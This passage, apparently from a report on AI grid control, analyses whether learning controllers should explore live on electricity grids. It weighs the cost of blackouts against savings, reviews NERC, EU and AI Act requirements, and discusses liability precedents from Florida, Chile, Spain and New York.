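or one blackout every 16 years. If the controller takes 14 random actions a day, as at ε = 0.05 with a decision every five minutes, no more than one in about 80,000 may lead to a blackout of this size.

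The calculation assumes that the controller would save nothing without live exploration, but a controller trained only in a simulator could already be useful. G should therefore include only what live exploration adds to training in simulation. As it stands, the calculation looks generous to live exploration, because sixteen years is a short interval for an event that Spain had never experienced on that scale, and an operator might well believe it could do better.

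If the simulator-trained controller achieves 90% of the saving, live exploration saves only another €10 million a year instead of €100 million, and the break-even probability falls by a factor of ten. The table varies both figures. The €4.5 billion row roughly corresponds to a blackout of all of Germany, whose economy is nearly three times as large as Spain's, and €10 billion would correspond to a blackout across several countries.

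| Saving from live exploration, per year | Cost of one blackout | Break-even probability, per year | One blackout every | Random actions per blackout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| €100 million | €0.4 billion | 25% | 4 years | 20,000 |
| €100 million | €1.6 billion | 6.25% | 16 years | 80,000 |
| €100 million | €4.5 billion | 2.2% | 45 years | 230,000 |
| €10 million | €1.6 billion | 0.63% | 160 years | 800,000 |
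| €10 million | €4.5 billion | 0.22% | 450 years | 2.3 million |
| €10 million | €10 billion | 0.1% | 1,000 years | 5 million |

The break-even probability differs by a factor of 250 between the first row and the last, so the economic argument depends heavily on its assumptions. The share of the saving that simulation can capture matters as much as the cost of a blackout, and is less certain. The agent that cleared TenneT's overloads by changing two or three substations did so in a model, and we cannot tell from that result how much of the benefit would remain on the real grid. If simulation captured only half of the saving, live exploration would add €50 million, and the second row's break-even probability would be about 3%.

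Two adjustments favour live exploration. If exploration lasts one year and the improvement lasts ten, the operator can accept ten times the probability of a blackout in that year, although new lines and power plants gradually make the lessons out of date. Live trials might also reveal a simulator error that would otherwise have caused a blackout later, so p should count only the net increase in risk. An adjustment for risk aversion would count against exploration, because the formula treats a €4.5 billion blackout as no worse than losing €100 million in each of 45 years, and most people would pay something extra to avoid the blackout.

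### The cost of not learning

Avoiding exploration can also mean forgoing savings. German grid operators had renewable plants hold back 9,379 gigawatt-hours in 2025, or 3.5% of the country's renewable generation, while mostly gas and hard-coal plants raised their output elsewhere. If a controller recovered 5% of this energy and it replaced gas power that emits about 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per MWh, nearly 190,000 tonnes of emissions would be avoided a year. At €100 a tonne, that is worth about €19 million. The redispatch bill already includes some of this amount, because European power plants have to buy emission permits.

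These are good reasons to develop learning controllers. An operator that refuses to use any of them loses the whole benefit, but one that refuses only live exploration loses just the part that simulation cannot provide. In the 90% case, that part is €10 million and about 19,000 tonnes a year. The loss would be larger where simulators are poor, which is also a reason to improve the simulators.

### Trials with a bounded loss

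The power law comes from data on transmission blackouts, and Carreras and colleagues explicitly exclude the smaller, more common outages on distribution grids. The worst case on a single feeder is much easier to limit.

If a failed trial cuts off a feeder that supplies 2 MW on average, a two-hour outage leaves 4 MWh undelivered, which costs about £93,000 at the British value of lost load. If a better voltage setting saves 1% of the feeder's energy, and energy costs £80 per MWh, the saving is about £14,000 a year, so the trials break even at one outage every six or seven years. If the same setting works on 100 similar feeders, the saving is £1.4 million a year, enough to cover 15 such outages. Live exploration can then be worth its cost even after subtracting the savings that could be found with a simulator, particularly since distribution companies often lack good models of their feeders.

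Learning could also save some of the renewable output lost to grid congestion. In 2025, congestion on distribution grids caused about 35% of the reduction in German renewable output, up from 26% the year before. But the bound on the harm from a failed trial holds only if the trial stays small and does not extend to a large fleet of devices that share a policy.

The burden on a few people can also be large even when the average is acceptable. The average EU customer was without power for 98 minutes in 2025, according to ACER. One failed trial would more than double that for customers on the trial feeder.

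### Who pays and who agreed

Most of the loss from a blackout would fall on people other than the operator. Anderson Economic Group estimated that the 2003 blackout cost workers and investors $4.2 billion in income and the affected utilities between $1 billion and $2 billion. Taking the middle of each range, the utilities bore less than a quarter of the total. If an operator kept all of the saving and paid a quarter of the damage, live exploration would look profitable to it at up to four times the blackout probability that is acceptable for society as a whole. Compensation rules and fines can narrow that gap.

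Customers would receive some of the benefit, because they pay for congestion through their bills. A saving of €100 million a year is about €1.20 for each of Germany's 84 million residents. The losses from a failed trial would be spread far less evenly. A shop might lose a day's sales, a factory might lose an oven, and someone who depends on a ventilator might die.

None of the customers who lose power in a failed trial would have agreed to it, and they could not easily opt out, since neighbours share the same wires. A survey of the value of lost load can find the average price at which people would accept a power cut, but that average does not give an operator permission to cut off someone who would refuse it. NERA also found that customers value an interruption differently when they have notice of it. An operator can give notice of planned work, but it cannot tell customers when an exploring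 controller will make a mistake.

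## What reliability standards, grid codes and AI law require before an action is taken

Customers cannot opt out of a trial on their own grid, so they depend on the rules that bind whoever runs it. Most of these rules predate learning controllers and do not mention exploration, so their implications for live exploration mostly have to be inferred. They set limits for the grid, require trained staff and make operators review certain changes to automatic equipment.

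### Operating limits in North America

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes mandatory standards for the bulk electric system, which includes most equipment at 100 kilovolts and above. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them for the United States. Canadian provinces also apply many of them, sometimes in their own versions. For example, the Alberta Electric System Operator's *System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon* takes effect in January 2028.

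NERC's *System Operating Limits Methodology for the Operations Horizon* (FAC-011), which has applied since April 2024, makes the N-1 criterion part of the test for whether a grid is within its limits. Before any contingency, line flows must be within their normal ratings, or within an emergency rating if operators can bring the flow back down in the time that rating allows. Under this criterion, the grid must also be able to lose any single generator, transmission circuit, transformer or shunt device without exceeding emergency ratings, becoming unstable or starting a cascade of outages.

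A trial can fail this test without overloading anything. In the earlier three-line example, opening line A when the city needs 1,000 MW would fail it in this way, and the operator would have to correct the violation.

When operators set stability limits, FAC-011 does not let them count on automatic equipment that cuts off some customers to save the rest, so they also cannot defend a risky trial by pointing to that equipment. They may plan to cut off customers by hand after a contingency only once they have made every other available adjustment.

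Operating limits depend on the grid's layout. ReliabilityFirst's *System Operating Limits* (2023), a presentation by one of the regional bodies that enforce NERC's standards, quotes the current definition, which makes limits "applicable to specified System configurations". A stability limit may therefore no longer apply once a controller switches to an unfamiliar layout. Changing three of the seven TenneT substations allowed about 600,000 layouts, and no operator would work out stability limits for all of them in advance. The controller could be restricted to layouts the operator had studied, but then it could not discover the others.

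### How long a violation may last

A companion standard, NERC's *Transmission Operations* (TOP-001), sets out what operators must do when the grid exceeds its limits, rather than banning every violation outright. An operator that finds a limit exceeded must start a plan to correct the problem and tell its *reliability coordinator*, the body that oversees a wider area, what it has done. For the most serious limits, whose violation could lead to instability or a cascade, the operator must not stay outside the limit longer than a set time, which NERC's glossary caps at 30 minutes.

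A trial that overloaded a line for five minutes would therefore not automatically violate TOP-001, provided the operator responded as required. The standard requires an assessment of the whole grid at least every 30 minutes, not a separate study before every switching action. A controller that decides every five minutes makes six decisions between assessments 30 minutes apart, and at ε = 0.05 there is a 26% chance that at least one of them is random. After a random action, the grid could spend up to half an hour in a state that nobody had assessed.

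TOP-001 does not explicitly require operators to know an action's likely effect before they take it. This weakens the usual case against live exploration, which relies partly on the premise that reliability rules do require this. The closest requirement in TOP-001 is the first, that each transmission operator act to maintain the reliability of its area. A random switching action whose effect nobody has studied is hard to reconcile with that duty, but this is an inference, and an auditor might accept a well-prepared trial.

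Operators must also inform their reliability coordinator, and any neighbours they know will be affected, of operations that could result in an emergency. An operator can do this for one planned test, but not easily for 14 random actions a day when neither the actions nor their times are set in advance.

### The person responsible

NERC's *Operating Personnel Credentials* (PER-003) requires certified people to staff the control-room positions that run the bulk electric system in real time. For a transmission operator, the certificate covers five areas: transmission operations, emergencies, system operations, protection and control, and voltage. Uncertified staff may perform these tasks only under the direct supervision of a certified operator at that position, who has "ultimate responsibility" for how they are performed.

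The standard does not mention automated controllers or require a person to approve every automatic action, and grids already rely on controls that act without human approval. A learning controller could probably comply if certified staff remained at their desks and could switch it off. Those staff would then be responsible for trials whose effects they did not know. They could check each action first if the controller acted every five minutes, but at ten actions a second they could only supervise the limits within which it worked.

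NERC's guidance goes further than its standards. In a November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC says the human operator should have the final say. The paper is not binding, but it gives a good idea of what reviewers would expect. Grid operators describe their own plans in similar terms. In *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid, presents machine learning as a source of forecasts and recommendations that help operators decide faster.

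A controller that only makes recommendations can still explore if operators follow them. If it recommends an unusual switching action to gather data and a tired dispatcher approves it, the grid undergoes an experiment even though a human had the final say. The approval offers protection only if the dispatcher knows the recommendation is experimental and has time to simulate it.

### Approval before an automatic scheme changes

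The clearest obstacle in the North American rules applies to *remedial action schemes*, which are automatic systems that detect predetermined conditions on the grid and respond, for example by disconnecting a generator or reconfiguring lines to prevent an overload. NERC's *Remedial Action Schemes* (PRC-012, 2023) requires the owner to submit a new or functionally modified scheme to the reliability coordinator before putting it into service. The coordinator has four full calendar months to review it, unless the two agree on another schedule. To get approval, the owner must then resolve every reliability problem the review identifies.

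A scheme counts as functionally modified if its owner changes the conditions it monitors, the actions it takes or its logic, "beyond correcting existing errors". Learning changes a controller's policy, which determines the action it takes in each condition, so each update appears to need a new review. A controller that updated its policy once a week would produce 52 versions in a year. Reviewing them one after another, at four months each, would take more than 17 years.

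An existing error is most naturally read as a place where the scheme departs from the design the coordinator approved, such as a wiring fault or a mistyped threshold. A learned update changes the design itself, so calling it error correction stretches the exception, even though the agent updates its policy because its earlier estimates were wrong.

The owner could arguably submit the learning process itself as the logic, with a fixed list of permitted actions, so that the coordinator's approval would cover later updates. But the owner also has to describe the scheme's actions and summarize any technical studies showing that those actions meet the grid's performance requirements. Those studies would have to hold for every policy the scheme might learn.

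PRC-012 classes a remedial action scheme as *limited impact* if it cannot cause or contribute to a cascade, instability, voltage collapse or badly damped oscillations, either by acting when it should not or by failing to act. For other schemes, the coordinating planner must check at least every five years that an unwanted operation caused by any single faulty component would leave the grid stable and within its ratings. An owner that could show that every action available to a learning controller would also leave the grid in that condition would have a strong case for approval. As with safe exploration, the owner would need to know the safety limits before learning began.

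Even an approved scheme would create a lot of work, because its owner must help analyze each operation within 120 days. The analysis must determine whether the right conditions triggered the operation, whether the scheme worked as designed and whether the grid responded in any unintended way. At 14 random actions a day, the owner would have to help analyze about 1,700 in each 120-day period. It is also unclear what "worked as designed" would mean for an action chosen at random.

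Some learning controllers fall outside NERC's definition of a remedial action scheme. The definition excludes ordinary generator controls, including automatic adjustment of output to balance supply and demand, and controllers that switch shunt reactors and capacitors to regulate voltage where operators would otherwise do it by hand. A controller that continuously optimizes the grid's layout might also fall outside it, because it does not wait for a predetermined condition. A controller that opens lines when one nears its rating, like the RL2Grid agents that stay idle below 95% loading, looks much more like a remedial action scheme.

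As a result, a controller that acts only in an emergency may need months of review, while one that switches lines continuously may need no approval under PRC-012. The continuous controller would still be subject to the operating limits, and a reliability coordinator would probably look into it. Whether PRC-012 applies depends on how people classify the controller, and the standard was not written with learning in mind.

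### Rules on software changes

CIP-010-4, the current version of the standard on changes to grid computers, also requires operators to keep a record of the software installed on important systems and to authorize any change to it. Whether a learned update counts as a change depends on how the operator describes the controller. If the record lists a version of the policy, every update needs authorization, but if the operator treats the policy's weights as data, like yesterday's demand figures, authorization may not be needed.

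The approved successor, NERC's *Cyber Security* (CIP-010-5), mostly removes this problem. It requires authorization only for changes that alter cyber security controls, such as passwords, network access or protection against malicious code. Its examples of acceptable evidence include records that authorize a system to automate changes. A controller that adjusted its own weights without changing security controls could probably comply.

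The new version's start date is not quite clear. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Approves Virtualization CIP Reliability Standards and Definitions* (2026) gives it as 1 April 2028, but also as the start of the first quarter to begin 24 months after 26 May 2026, which would be July 2028.

For the most important control systems, CIP-010-5 requires operators to test such changes before they take effect. They can use a test environment that closely resembles the real one, or the system in service if they minimize adverse effects. These tests are meant to check that security controls still work, so a controller with an updated policy could pass them all and still open the wrong line.

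### Preparing an action in Europe

In the European Union, Regulation 2017/1485 contains the main rules for operating transmission grids. Each transmission operator sets limits for voltage, current and stability, and must be able to stay within them after any contingency on its list. In continental Europe, the normal voltage range on a 400-kilovolt grid is 360 to 420 kilovolts, with some national exceptions. Each operator must run a contingency analysis at least every 15 minutes, twice as often as NERC's minimum.

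The Regulation uses the term *remedial actions* for the measures that operators take to keep or restore security. These include manual as well as automatic measures, such as switching lines, adjusting transformers or paying power plants to change their output. Operators must use their monitoring and contingency analyses to design and prepare these actions and to choose the most effective and economical ones. They must also consider the risk that changing the grid's layout could itself cause a failure, and coordinate with other operators that the action would affect.

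This comes closer than anything in TOP-001 to requiring operators to understand an action before taking it, because they can hardly prepare an action, or judge whether it will be effective, without some idea of what it does. The coupling at Landesbergen in 2006, which the dispatchers did not simulate, would be difficult to defend under these rules.

An exploratory action does not fit neatly into the category of remedial actions, which are meant to deal with security problems. An agent may open a line when there is no such problem, just to learn what happens. The Regulation does not explicitly ban this, but it does require the grid to meet the N-1 criterion afterwards, except during the time needed for switching sequences or for preparing and taking remedial actions. Treating a training run of 100,000 steps as one long switching sequence would strain that exception.

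A controller could comply by choosing only among actions that a contingency analysis has cleared. If the analysis shows that 40 layouts are secure, the controller may try any of them to learn which causes the lowest losses. This is still exploration, because the controller does not know how good each layout is, but the operator knows enough about the risk to allow it. The analysis would have to be repeated as demand changed, and it would be only as reliable as its data.

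The Regulation also lets operators test their own equipment on the grid for a limited period, provided they give advance notice and affect normal operation as little as possible. These provisions suit a planned test with a defined purpose better than a controller that generates its own tests for months.

### When a grid controller is high-risk AI

The EU's AI Act adds requirements for the controller as a product. It classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended as *safety components* in the supply of electricity. Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, test against measures they chose beforehand, keep logs and make human oversight possible. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties until 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include electricity supply.

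It is unclear whether a learning controller is a safety component. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines one as a component that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. A controller that could black out a city seems to meet this definition. But the Act's introductory text describes safety components of infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but are not necessary for it to function. By this description, a program that warns of overloads is a safety component, but one that sets the voltage the grid needs to operate might not be. The introductory text helps to interpret the law but does not override it, so a cautious operator would assume the controller is high-risk.

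The Act explicitly allows high-risk systems to keep learning in service. Article 15 requires their developers to reduce the risk of *feedback loops*, in which biased outputs influence the system's later inputs. A grid controller is vulnerable to these loops because its actions determine much of what it observes. The standard remedy is more exploration, which could increase the risk to the grid.

Article 43 requires a provider to repeat its *conformity assessment*, the check that a system meets the Act's requirements, after a substantial modification. Changes that the provider determined in advance and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial. For instance, a provider could document that a controller will adjust a voltage setting between 98% and 102% of nominal, and how its performance may vary. Learning inside that range would need no new assessment. Predetermining what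 an agent will learn is harder if its purpose is to discover layouts nobody has thought of.

The AI Act is more permissive than PRC-012 about changes to a system. Providers of AI used in electricity systems carry out the conformity assessment themselves, and an unplanned change triggers a new assessment only if it affects compliance or alters the AI system's intended purpose. Under PRC-012, the reliability coordinator must approve any functional change to a remedial action scheme before the owner puts it into service.

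Providers may also test a high-risk system in real conditions before they put it into service. Article 60 requires a testing plan and the approval of the national market surveillance authority. In countries whose law permits tacit approval, the test counts as approved if the authority does not respond within 30 days. A test may last up to six months and can be extended once for up to another six. At one decision every five minutes, a full year allows about 105,000 steps, almost exactly the number that the best PPO agent in Zetto and colleagues' comparison needed on a 14-bus grid.

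Article 60 requires that it be possible to effectively reverse and disregard the system's decisions, and this condition matters more than the time limit. An operator can reverse a small voltage change on a feeder, but not a cascading failure. A transmission trial would therefore meet the condition only if the operator had first shown that it could not cause anything irreversible.

Article 60 also requires informed consent from the people who take part in a test. The Act does not make clear whether living on a feeder that a controller is adjusting counts as taking part. If so, a provider would need consent from every household on the feeder, and one refusal could stop the trial. If not, customers would bear the risk without the protection that the Act gives to participants.

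### Voltage bands and what they leave free

Far fewer of these rules apply to distribution grids. NERC's standards mostly exclude local distribution, and Regulation 2017/1485 mainly covers transmission. For a controller that adjusts feeder voltages, the most relevant rule is the one that limits customers' supply voltage to a set range.

| Place | Rule | Permitted supply voltage |
|---|---|---|
| Much of Europe | EN 50160, a European standard | 207 to 253 volts |
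| Great Britain | Electricity Safety, Quality and Continuity Regulations 2002 | 216.2 to 253 volts |
| United States | ANSI C84.1, a national standard, normal range | 114 to 126 volts |

EN 50160 applies the European band to only 95% of the ten-minute averages in each week, and the rest may fall as low as 195.5 volts. A week has 1,008 such periods, so the voltage may be below the band in about 50 of them, or more than eight hours. Those hours could all fall on the same evening because the standard, like the guarantee on average in safe reinforcement learning, does not restrict when violations occur. The British limits do not have this weekly allowance.

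These rules don't prescribe a particular voltage within the band or say how an operator should choose one. A controller may try 228 volts today and 233 tomorrow to find out which wastes less energy. The rules don't require a distribution company to get approval for this or to tell anyone that the choice was experimental, but national licences, state regulators and the company's own procedures may impose other conditions.

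The controller has less freedom than the width of the band suggests, because voltage normally falls along a feeder and the same setting has to suit both the first customer and the last. If the voltage drops by 25 volts along the feeder on a winter evening, the European band of 46 volts leaves the controller a range of only 21 volts. On a sunny day, rooftop solar panels can instead raise the voltage at the far end. A controller that measured voltage only at the substation could let the voltage elsewhere on the feeder leave the band without detecting it.

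Grid connection rules also cover devices in people's homes. EU Regulation 2016/631 requires new generators in continental Europe, including most home solar inverters, to be capable of running without a time limit between 49 and 51 hertz. A shared control policy that learned to switch off 500,000 inverters at 49.8 hertz would seem to defeat this requirement. Random disconnections by a learning controller are harder to classify, because the rule covers what the equipment can do and owners may still switch inverters off for other reasons. Each disconnection might be permitted even if their combined effect was dangerous.

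### Neutral rules, exemptions and sandboxes

Most reliability standards are technology-neutral. They set a result and let the operator decide how to achieve it, so they generally do not ban learning controllers. A learning controller that kept the grid within its limits would satisfy FAC-011 as well as a human dispatcher would. But the same requirements apply during training, so an operator cannot ask for a looser N-1 requirement while its controller is still learning.

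NERC's security standards allow some exemptions, but these would do little to let a learning controller explore. FERC (2026) explains in its rule approving the new versions of the standards that an operator can be excused from a requirement that a device is technically unable to meet, but must then find an equally effective alternative. NERC's example is a "black box" device with fixed internal software and few settings. The exemption covers security functions, such as recording certain events. It does not let an operator exceed a line rating, even if the operator's controller is a neural network that is hard to interpret.

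In a *regulatory sandbox*, a regulator supervises a trial for a limited time and may relax certain rules or promise not to punish some violations. The AI Act provides for national sandboxes and protects participants from fines under the Act if they follow the agreed plan in good faith. If the authority responsible for another law takes part and gives guidance, the protection extends to fines under that law. An energy regulator could therefore reduce the legal risk of testing a learning controller by joining the trial.

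A sandbox does not change the grid's physical limits or an operator's duty to keep the grid secure, and protection from fines would not suspend Regulation 2017/1485. In Great Britain, the energy regulator Ofgem also has a sandbox, which can give innovators temporary relief from some market and network rules, for example to test a new tariff or a local energy market. For a learning controller, relief from rules that demand paperwork suited to fixed software would be more valuable than relief from rules that prevent overloads.

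### What is barred, what needs approval and what is free

The legal position depends less on whether a controller learns than on what it can do and how much the operator knows beforehand.

| Form of live exploration | Position | How firm the conclusion is |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission trials that leave the grid outside its most serious limits for more than 30 minutes | Barred in North America | Stated in TOP-001 and NERC's glossary |
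| Transmission trials that keep the grid outside the N-1 criterion | Barred in the EU, with short exceptions; operators must correct them in North America | Stated in the rules |
| Random transmission switching that nobody has studied | Probably incompatible with operators' duties, more clearly in the EU | Inference |
| A remedial action scheme that updates its policy as it learns | Needs approval for each functional change in North America | Inference from the definition of a change |
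| Choosing among transmission layouts that a contingency analysis has cleared | Probably allowed under human supervision | Inference |
| Real-world testing of a high-risk controller before it enters service | Will need an approved plan in the EU | Stated in the AI Act, if the controller is high-risk |
| Varying the voltage on one feeder inside the permitted band | No specific approval under the voltage rules | Inference from their silence |

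These rules partly support the argument that live exploration is dangerous, because engineers wrote many of them after blackouts. They are weaker evidence about small trials on distribution grids, where the lack of a specific rule may only mean that no regulator has considered the question.

The rules can also change quickly. In July 2026, FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026) ordered NERC to file new or modified standards by the end of the year. The order covers data centres and other computing facilities as users of electricity, not AI that controls the grid. But FERC could use the same power to require a standard for learning controllers, and that standard might prohibit live exploration or set conditions for approving it.

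## Who is liable when an experiment causes an outage

An operator whose learning controller caused a blackout could face penalties from regulators, claims for damages from customers, and action against its licence or its managers. A penalty usually depends on whether the operator broke a rule, while a claim for damages depends on how careless the operator was and who is suing.

### Penalties for breaching reliability standards

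In the United States, an operator can be penalised for an experiment that violates a NERC standard, even if no customers lose power. An experiment that causes an outage without violating a standard should not lead to a penalty. NERC and its regional bodies can impose penalties, subject to review by FERC, which can also conduct its own investigations.

The maximum penalty was originally $1 million per violation per day, according to the Federal Register's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustments* (2016). In August 2026 it was $1,584,648, according to eCFR's *Civil Monetary Penalty Inflation Adjustment*. FERC applies the maximum in force when it assesses the penalty, even if the violation happened years earlier. In theory, one violation that lasted through a 347-day training run could cost about $550 million. After FERC assesses a penalty, the government must still win in court, where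 the case starts afresh, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Enforcement*, which describes a 2025 market-manipulation case.

Actual penalties have been far smaller, as the best-known case shows.

### Florida, 26 February 2008

The 2008 Florida blackout is a close precedent for a live experiment that went wrong, because it began when an engineer was testing faulty equipment on a working grid. FERC's *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2009) gives the facts that FERC, NERC and the utility, Florida Power and Light (FPL), agreed on.

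On 23 and 24 February, dispatchers in Miami tried to disconnect a shunt reactor at the Flagami substation by opening its circuit switcher. Both times, a relay tripped a breaker. FPL sent a protection engineer to investigate on 26 February. The engineer disabled the reactor's main protection and the backup for a failed breaker, and the equipment stayed in service for about 37 minutes without either. The engineer told the dispatcher about disabling the main protection but not the backup, and the dispatcher did not understand that any protection was off. The system operator, who supervised the dispatchers, did not know about either change, so nobody reassessed the grid.

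A gauge showed that the switcher contained insulating gas, which normally means it works. But the gauge had failed, and the switcher's contacts were fused shut. When the dispatcher opened it at the engineer's request, an arc burned for 17 to 19 seconds and spread to the neighbouring reactor's switcher, where it short-circuited all three phases. Both layers of local protection were disabled, so equipment elsewhere had to clear the fault, which took about 1.7 seconds. The lower two-thirds of Florida lost 22 transmission lines, 4,300 MW of generation and 3,650 MW of demand. About 950,000 customer accounts lost power for up to three hours.

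In October 2009, FPL settled for $25 million without admitting any violation. It paid $10 million each to the US Treasury and NERC, and could spend the other $5 million on reliability improvements beyond what the standards required. FPL could not recover the money through customer rates. It also had to train its field engineers to get express permission from system operators before switching or working on live equipment. A controller that took random actions without permission would do what this training was meant to prevent.

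FERC's staff took into account that FPL's actions were "neither intentional nor fraudulent" and that the company had cooperated fully. If a trial of a learning controller caused a similar outage, the operator might face a larger penalty, because it could hardly call the random action an accident, even if it never intended a blackout.

The order is a weak precedent, however. Commissioner Marc Spitzer supported the settlement but objected that it listed only broad categories of standards, without explaining which standards FPL had allegedly violated or how. Other operators cannot tell from the order whether the live test was a violation or only the disabled protection and poor communication were.

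### Chile since February 2025

The blackout that hit almost all of Chile on 25 February 2025 also began with protection equipment. The system operator's fault study, Coordinador Eléctrico Nacional's *EAF 089 2025* (2025), traced it to the control and communications scheme of the relays on a 500-kilovolt line owned by Interchile. According to 24 Horas' *Apagón del 25F* (2026), court rulings identify unannounced work on that communications system as the trigger.

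Chile's electricity regulator, the SEC, charged the system operator and eight companies in August 2025, according to La Tercera's *Apagón 25F*. It first fined the transmission companies Interchile, Transelec and Alfa Transmisora and the system operator's directors, according to CNN Chile's *SEC posterga hasta julio alza en cuentas de luz*. It later fined CGE Transmisión and Engie about 4.2 billion pesos each, bringing the total to more than 29 billion pesos, or about $30 million, according to TVR's *corte de luz*.

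In November 2026, the Santiago Court of Appeals annulled the fines on five directors, each about 20 million pesos ($20,000). The SEC had accused them of failing in their duty of oversight by letting the system carry 1,800 MW when the reference value was 1,600 MW. The court found the charges "unacceptably vague and diffuse" because the SEC had not specified what each director had done or failed to do, or how that had contributed to the blackout. It also held that a bad outcome alone did not prove negligence. One judge dissented, arguing that the risks were known beforehand and called for more precautions.

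Chile's consumer agency filed two collective lawsuits against Interchile and Transelec within weeks of the blackout, according to Radio Antillanca's *sernac demanda colectivamente a empresas electricas causantes del mega apagon* (2025). In late November 2026, the authorities had still not settled which companies had to compensate customers. An expert cited in Peña's *A casi dos años del apagón del 25F* (2026) put the theoretical total compensation at $120 million to $140 million.

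### Spain since April 2025

Spain had opened many cases but completed few by December 2026. Ara's *Competition points to Red Eléctrica for its role during the blackout* (2026) reports that the energy regulator, the CNMC, began proceedings against the transmission operator, Red Eléctrica, on 17 April 2026, along with another 19 concerning power plants. It opened more the following week. CNMC (2026) stressed that opening these cases did not prejudge their outcome or attribute the cause of the blackout to the companies. Some of the cases concern conduct on other days, which investigators found while looking into the blackout.

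The cases may take 9 to 18 months, depending on how serious the alleged infringement is, so the longest could run until late 2027. The regulator expects to close about fifty of them in March 2027 and has left Red Eléctrica's until last, according to Qué!'s *Las multas de la CNMC por el gran apagón eléctrico* (2026). El Español's *La CNMC ya tiene cuantificadas las primeras sanciones por el apagón* (2026) reports that by 3 December 2026 the regulator had calculated the first fines but not yet sent them to the companies. These fines are for minor infringements, which carry a maximum of €600,000, according to Qué!'s *La CNMC prepara las primeras multas por el apagón* (2026). Only three cases involve alleged "very serious" infringements, and one of them is against Redeia, Red Eléctrica's parent company.

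The regulator has already cut Red Eléctrica's incentive payments as system operator by 84% for the year of the blackout, according to *La CNMC recorta un 84% los incentivos a Red Eléctrica* (Leal, 2026). The cut was an adjustment to the company's regulated income, not a penalty for causing the blackout.

### Why customers can rarely sue

Many utilities have regulator-approved terms of service, called tariffs, that exclude liability for outages caused by ordinary negligence. Customers can then recover damages only for gross negligence or wilful misconduct. Some countries set similar limits by law. In Germany, a federal regulation caps a grid operator's liability for property damage caused through ordinary negligence at €5,000 per low-voltage customer.

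A utility's liability for outages is limited because it has to serve everyone in its area at regulated prices. It cannot turn away a factory that would lose millions in an outage, or charge that factory more to cover the risk. One mistake can also affect millions of people. Without a limit, the utility would have to raise everyone's bills to cover possible claims, and households would in effect insure businesses with much more to lose.

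Two cases from New York City's blackout of July 1977 show the limits of this protection. In *Food Pageant v. Consolidated Edison* (1981), a grocery chain sued over spoiled food and lost business. The utility's tariff protected it from claims for ordinary negligence, but the jury found gross negligence, which the trial judge had defined as failing to exercise even slight care. The jurors had heard that the system operator did not cut off some customers in time to keep the power on for the rest, and that some generators that could have helped were unstaffed. New York's highest court upheld the verdict. Three years later, it ruled that Consolidated Edison could not contest gross negligence in other suits over the same blackout, so a finding of gross negligence in one case can make a utility liable in many others.

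*Strauss v. Belle Realty* (1985) limited who could bring those suits. Julius Strauss, a 77-year-old tenant, fell on dark basement stairs while going to get water because the building's electric pump had stopped. He had a contract with Consolidated Edison for his apartment, but his landlord held the contract for the shared areas. To keep liability within manageable bounds, the court ruled that the utility owed Strauss no duty in the shared areas, even if it had been grossly negligent. A court that followed *Strauss* could dismiss claims from many people injured by a failed experiment, however reckless the experiment was.

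### Could a random action be gross negligence?

Live exploration would arguably lose the usual protection, which covers ordinary errors, such as a dispatcher misjudging the effect of a switching action. An operator who lets a controller explore at random has not made this kind of error, because the operator chose to let it act without knowing what would happen. The operator would also have had ample warning, since researchers have described the danger since 2004 and random switching brings down simulated grids within hours. And the operator would have taken the risk to gain information, at a time when the grid may not have needed any action.

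Someone who knows of a serious danger and exposes others to it without an urgent reason is usually considered reckless. New York's highest court has described gross negligence as conduct that shows reckless disregard for the rights of others. If a court found that a random switching action fit that description, the tariff would no longer protect the operator from its own customers' claims.

This argument is untested, since no court appears to have ruled on an outage caused by an exploring controller. Its weakest point is the claim that the danger is serious. Utilities routinely and knowingly accept small risks, for example when they postpone maintenance, and courts do not treat every such decision as reckless. An operator that had simulated each action, limited the controller to a few voltage settings and kept staff ready to switch it off would have exercised much more than slight care. The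 argument is far stronger against random switching on a transmission grid that nobody has studied.

Studying the risk beforehand could help or hurt the operator in court. If the study puts the chance of a blackout at one in a million per trial, it is evidence of care, but if it puts the chance at one in a thousand, it is evidence that the operator knew the danger and went ahead. An operator that commissions no study avoids creating evidence that it knew the danger, but it also has little to show that it took any care.

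The Chilean ruling suggests that foreseeability and records would affect individuals' liability too. *Apagón del 25F* (Peña, 2026) reports that the court thought it unreasonable to blame the directors for not guarding against a risk that nobody had noticed and that they could not plausibly have foreseen. A director who had approved random switching would find that defence harder to use. The controller's log would also show when each action was taken and whether it was random, the kind of detail the SEC's charges lacked.

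### Whether liability deters

A good objection to the liability argument is that the threat of lawsuits may do little to stop an operator from experimenting if customers can rarely recover their losses. Utilities bore less than a quarter of the estimated cost of the 2003 North American blackout, and customers can even pay for restoring supply. Spain's regulator put that cost at €38.7 million after the 2025 blackout and passed it on to customers, according to Público's *La CNMC fija el coste de reposición posapagón en 38,7 millones* (2026).

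Regulatory penalties fill part of this gap, because a regulator does not have to prove gross negligence and can forbid a company to recover the penalty through its rates, as FERC did with FPL. But these penalties are often small compared with the damage. FPL's $25 million penalty was about $26 per affected account. A Spanish fine of €600,000 would be 0.15% of the lowest estimate of the blackout's cost to the country.

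Conditions on how a company operates may be a stronger deterrent than fines. The FPL settlement required quarterly progress reports, an independent audit and two extra engineers to study the grid. González (2026) reports in *Spain's competition regulator denounces Red Eléctrica for coordination failures* that the regulator rebuked Red Eléctrica over its coordination of the restoration and called on it to exercise more control over the power stations involved.

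Losing a licence would be worse still, since a grid company cannot operate without one. After storm outages in Santiago in August 2024, the Chilean authorities began a process that could have ended Enel's concession to distribute electricity. In August 2026, the Santiago Court of Appeals upheld the SEC's finding that Enel was responsible for the outages and rejected its argument that strong winds had made them unavoidable, according to CNN Chile's *Enel sufre derrota en tribunales por apagón de 2024* (2026). Since even strong winds do not always excuse a company, it is unlikely to be excused for an outage caused by a controller it installed itself.

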